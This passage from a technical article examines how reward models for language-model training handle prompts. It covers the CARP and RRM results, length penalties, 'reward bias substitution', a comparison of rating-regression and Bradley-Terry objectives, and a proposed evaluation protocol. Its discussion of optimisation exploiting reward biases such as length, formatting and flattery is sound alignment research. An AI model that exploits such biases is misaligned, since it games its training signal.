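| Gemma 9B, safety | 89.7 | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| Gemma 2B, all pairs | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.5 |
| Gemma 2B, safety | 83.2 | 68.9 | 79.1 |

CARP beat standard training overall at both sizes, but RRM did better than CARP at the smaller size. Both methods lost accuracy on safety. In best-of-8 sampling, CARP raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.3% to 49.9% and left the ordinary win rate unchanged at 41.0%.

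Two rewriting tests are more relevant to whether the models use the prompt. The standard 9-billion-parameter model preferred an on-topic response to a long, slightly off-topic one 50.0% of the time, and CARP did 64.2% of the time. When two versions of a response differed only in length, the standard model chose the same side about three quarters of the time, while CARP was nearly indifferent, at 48%. But each comparison used a single prompt, so the tests do not show whether CARP would change its preference if the user asked for a long or a short answer. Its developers acknowledge that the alignment score may favour answers that are on topic but false.

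### Penalising known biases

A more common approach is to penalise a specific bias. ODIN, for example, targets only length. A penalty on the correlation between score and length acts on g, because h is uncorrelated with length. It therefore doesn't help a model that ignores requests for brevity to follow them.

A penalty on the mutual information between score and length is broader than a penalty on their correlation, and can reduce valid interaction between prompt and response. Suppose a reward model gives z points to a response of standardised length z when the user asks for detail, and −z points when the user asks for brevity. If the two requests are equally common, score and length are uncorrelated but not independent, because the scores of very long responses vary more. Driving the mutual information to zero would remove the reward model's correct use of these requests.

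Even the milder penalty can damage g. Suppose a reward model measures completeness perfectly, and completeness has a correlation of 0.6 with length. To remove all correlation with length, developers would subtract 0.6 times the standardised length from the standardised score, which would lower the score's correlation with completeness from 1 to 0.8. Developers can limit this damage by penalising only the part of the model's length preference that people do not share when content is held fixed.

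Correcting one bias can also strengthen the effect of another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this "reward bias substitution" and argue that corrections along a single axis redirect optimisation pressure. For example, suppose a reward model gives 2 undeserved points per standard deviation of length and 1 per standard deviation of formatting. Suppose also that the two features are independent and Gaussian in the reference model's responses. By Zhao's formula with β = 1, the best attainable language model shifts average length by 2 standard deviations and average formatting by 1. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model is (2² + 1²)/2 = 2.5.

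If the developers remove the length bias and train until the language model has moved as far as before, formatting is the only direction left, so it shifts by √5, or about 2.2 standard deviations. The bias towards formatting has not changed, but its effect has more than doubled. If β had been held at 1, the shift would have stayed at 1, so the increase depends on how far the developers train. They would miss it if they checked only length.

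### Ratings instead of choices

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared training objectives using the same base model and responses. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs, with five random seeds for each objective, and measured the mismatch penalty under random prompts. The penalty was 2.75 standard deviations for regression on the ratings and 2.00 for Bradley-Terry training, though the two objectives gave almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs.

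| Training objective | Mismatch penalty | Penalty in within-prompt standard deviations | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | 2.75 | 3.4 | 0.74 |
| Bradley-Terry on choices | 2.00 | 2.9 | 0.75 |
| Bradley-Terry with the rating difference as a margin | 2.60 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| Regression on choices (1 for chosen, 0 for rejected) | 1.95 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| Regression on rating differences only | 2.38 | 3.2 | 0.77 |
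| Regression with prompt means shuffled | 2.91 | 3.3 | 0.76 |

The graded ratings seem to matter more than the choice of loss, which does not explain the difference. Regression gives no larger a penalty than Bradley-Terry when both are trained only on which response won, and Bradley-Terry comes close to regression when it is also trained on the margin. Correct prompt means do not explain the difference either, since shuffling them does not lower the penalty.

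Part of the difference comes from the unit of measurement. The published penalty is divided by the standard deviation of all the scores, which includes variation between prompts. Bradley-Terry training does not constrain that variation, which made up 54% of the variance in its scores, compared with 33% for regression. The middle column gives a rough correction, calculated from the reported averages, that divides each penalty by √(1 − between-prompt share). With this correction, regression's lead over Bradley-Terry falls from 38% to about 14%, and the margin version of Bradley-Terry has the largest penalty.

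Training settings account for some of the rest. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had tuned the settings for the two main objectives separately, and regression's penalty fell to 2.40 when it used those chosen for Bradley-Terry. At 0.6 billion parameters, regression again had a larger penalty than Bradley-Terry (2.51 against 1.88), but its pair accuracy was lower (0.69 against 0.73).

A larger mismatch penalty does not imply a smaller S, because sibling responses may lose the same amount of reward under a wrong prompt. The experiment therefore suggests that graded ratings make reward models more sensitive to irrelevant answers, but it does not measure whether they also make the preference between two relevant answers depend more on the prompt.

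### Measuring the change

Neither Mao and colleagues, CARP's developers, nor Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report S before and after training. Mao and colleagues come closest, plotting the prompt-free and prompt-related gaps at four stages of training on their two constructed datasets. But they use the prompt-free gap to select the training pairs, so its decline is partly just evidence that the algorithm worked as designed.

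A lower S should not be the goal in itself. Suppose people prefer a careful answer to a careless one by 3 points for a botanist and by 1 point for a child. A reward model that misses the difference between the readers gives a lead of 2 points for both. Three attempts to improve it might have these results:

| | Lead for the botanist | Lead for the child | S | Mean squared error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
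| People | 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Before | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Learns part of the difference | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Loses credit for care | 1 | −1 | 0.00 | 4 |
| Adjusts in the wrong direction | 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 4 |

The only real improvement barely changes S. The largest fall in S comes from a model that now prefers the careless answer for the child. The model that matches the human S exactly has the difference between the readers backwards. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs human judgements as well as shares.

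1. Before training, set aside groups of sibling responses with related prompts that fit all of them. Include prompts that should reverse the preference, prompts that should not, and paraphrases.
2. Have two separate groups of people judge the responses under every prompt, so that rating noise does not count as error.
3. Train the standard and the modified reward model from the same base, with the same number of updates and at least five shared seeds. Seeds matter because the Bradley-Terry penalty above ranged from 1.67 to 2.25 across them.
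4. Add a control that keeps the procedure but removes its information about the prompt. For selection by t, choose pairs by their ordinary reward gap. For CARP, shuffle the alignment scores among the pairs.
5. Score the same tables with every model. Report Var g, Var h and S, then rescale the scores to the human judgements and report the response and interaction errors, with the share of correct and incorrect reversals.
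6. Resample tables and seeds independently, using the same draws for all models, and give intervals for the differences.
7. Optimise a language model against each reward model to the same distance from the reference model. Measure the penalised feature and several others, such as formatting, confidence and flattery, and add the new responses to the tables.

With 200 groups of four responses and five prompts, each reward model has to produce 4,000 scores, so three versions with five seeds each require 60,000. The human judgements cost more, but they can be reused for every later method. Benchmark accuracy should be reported by category alongside these results, because RRM and CARP improved overall accuracy on the Gemma models but reduced it on safety.
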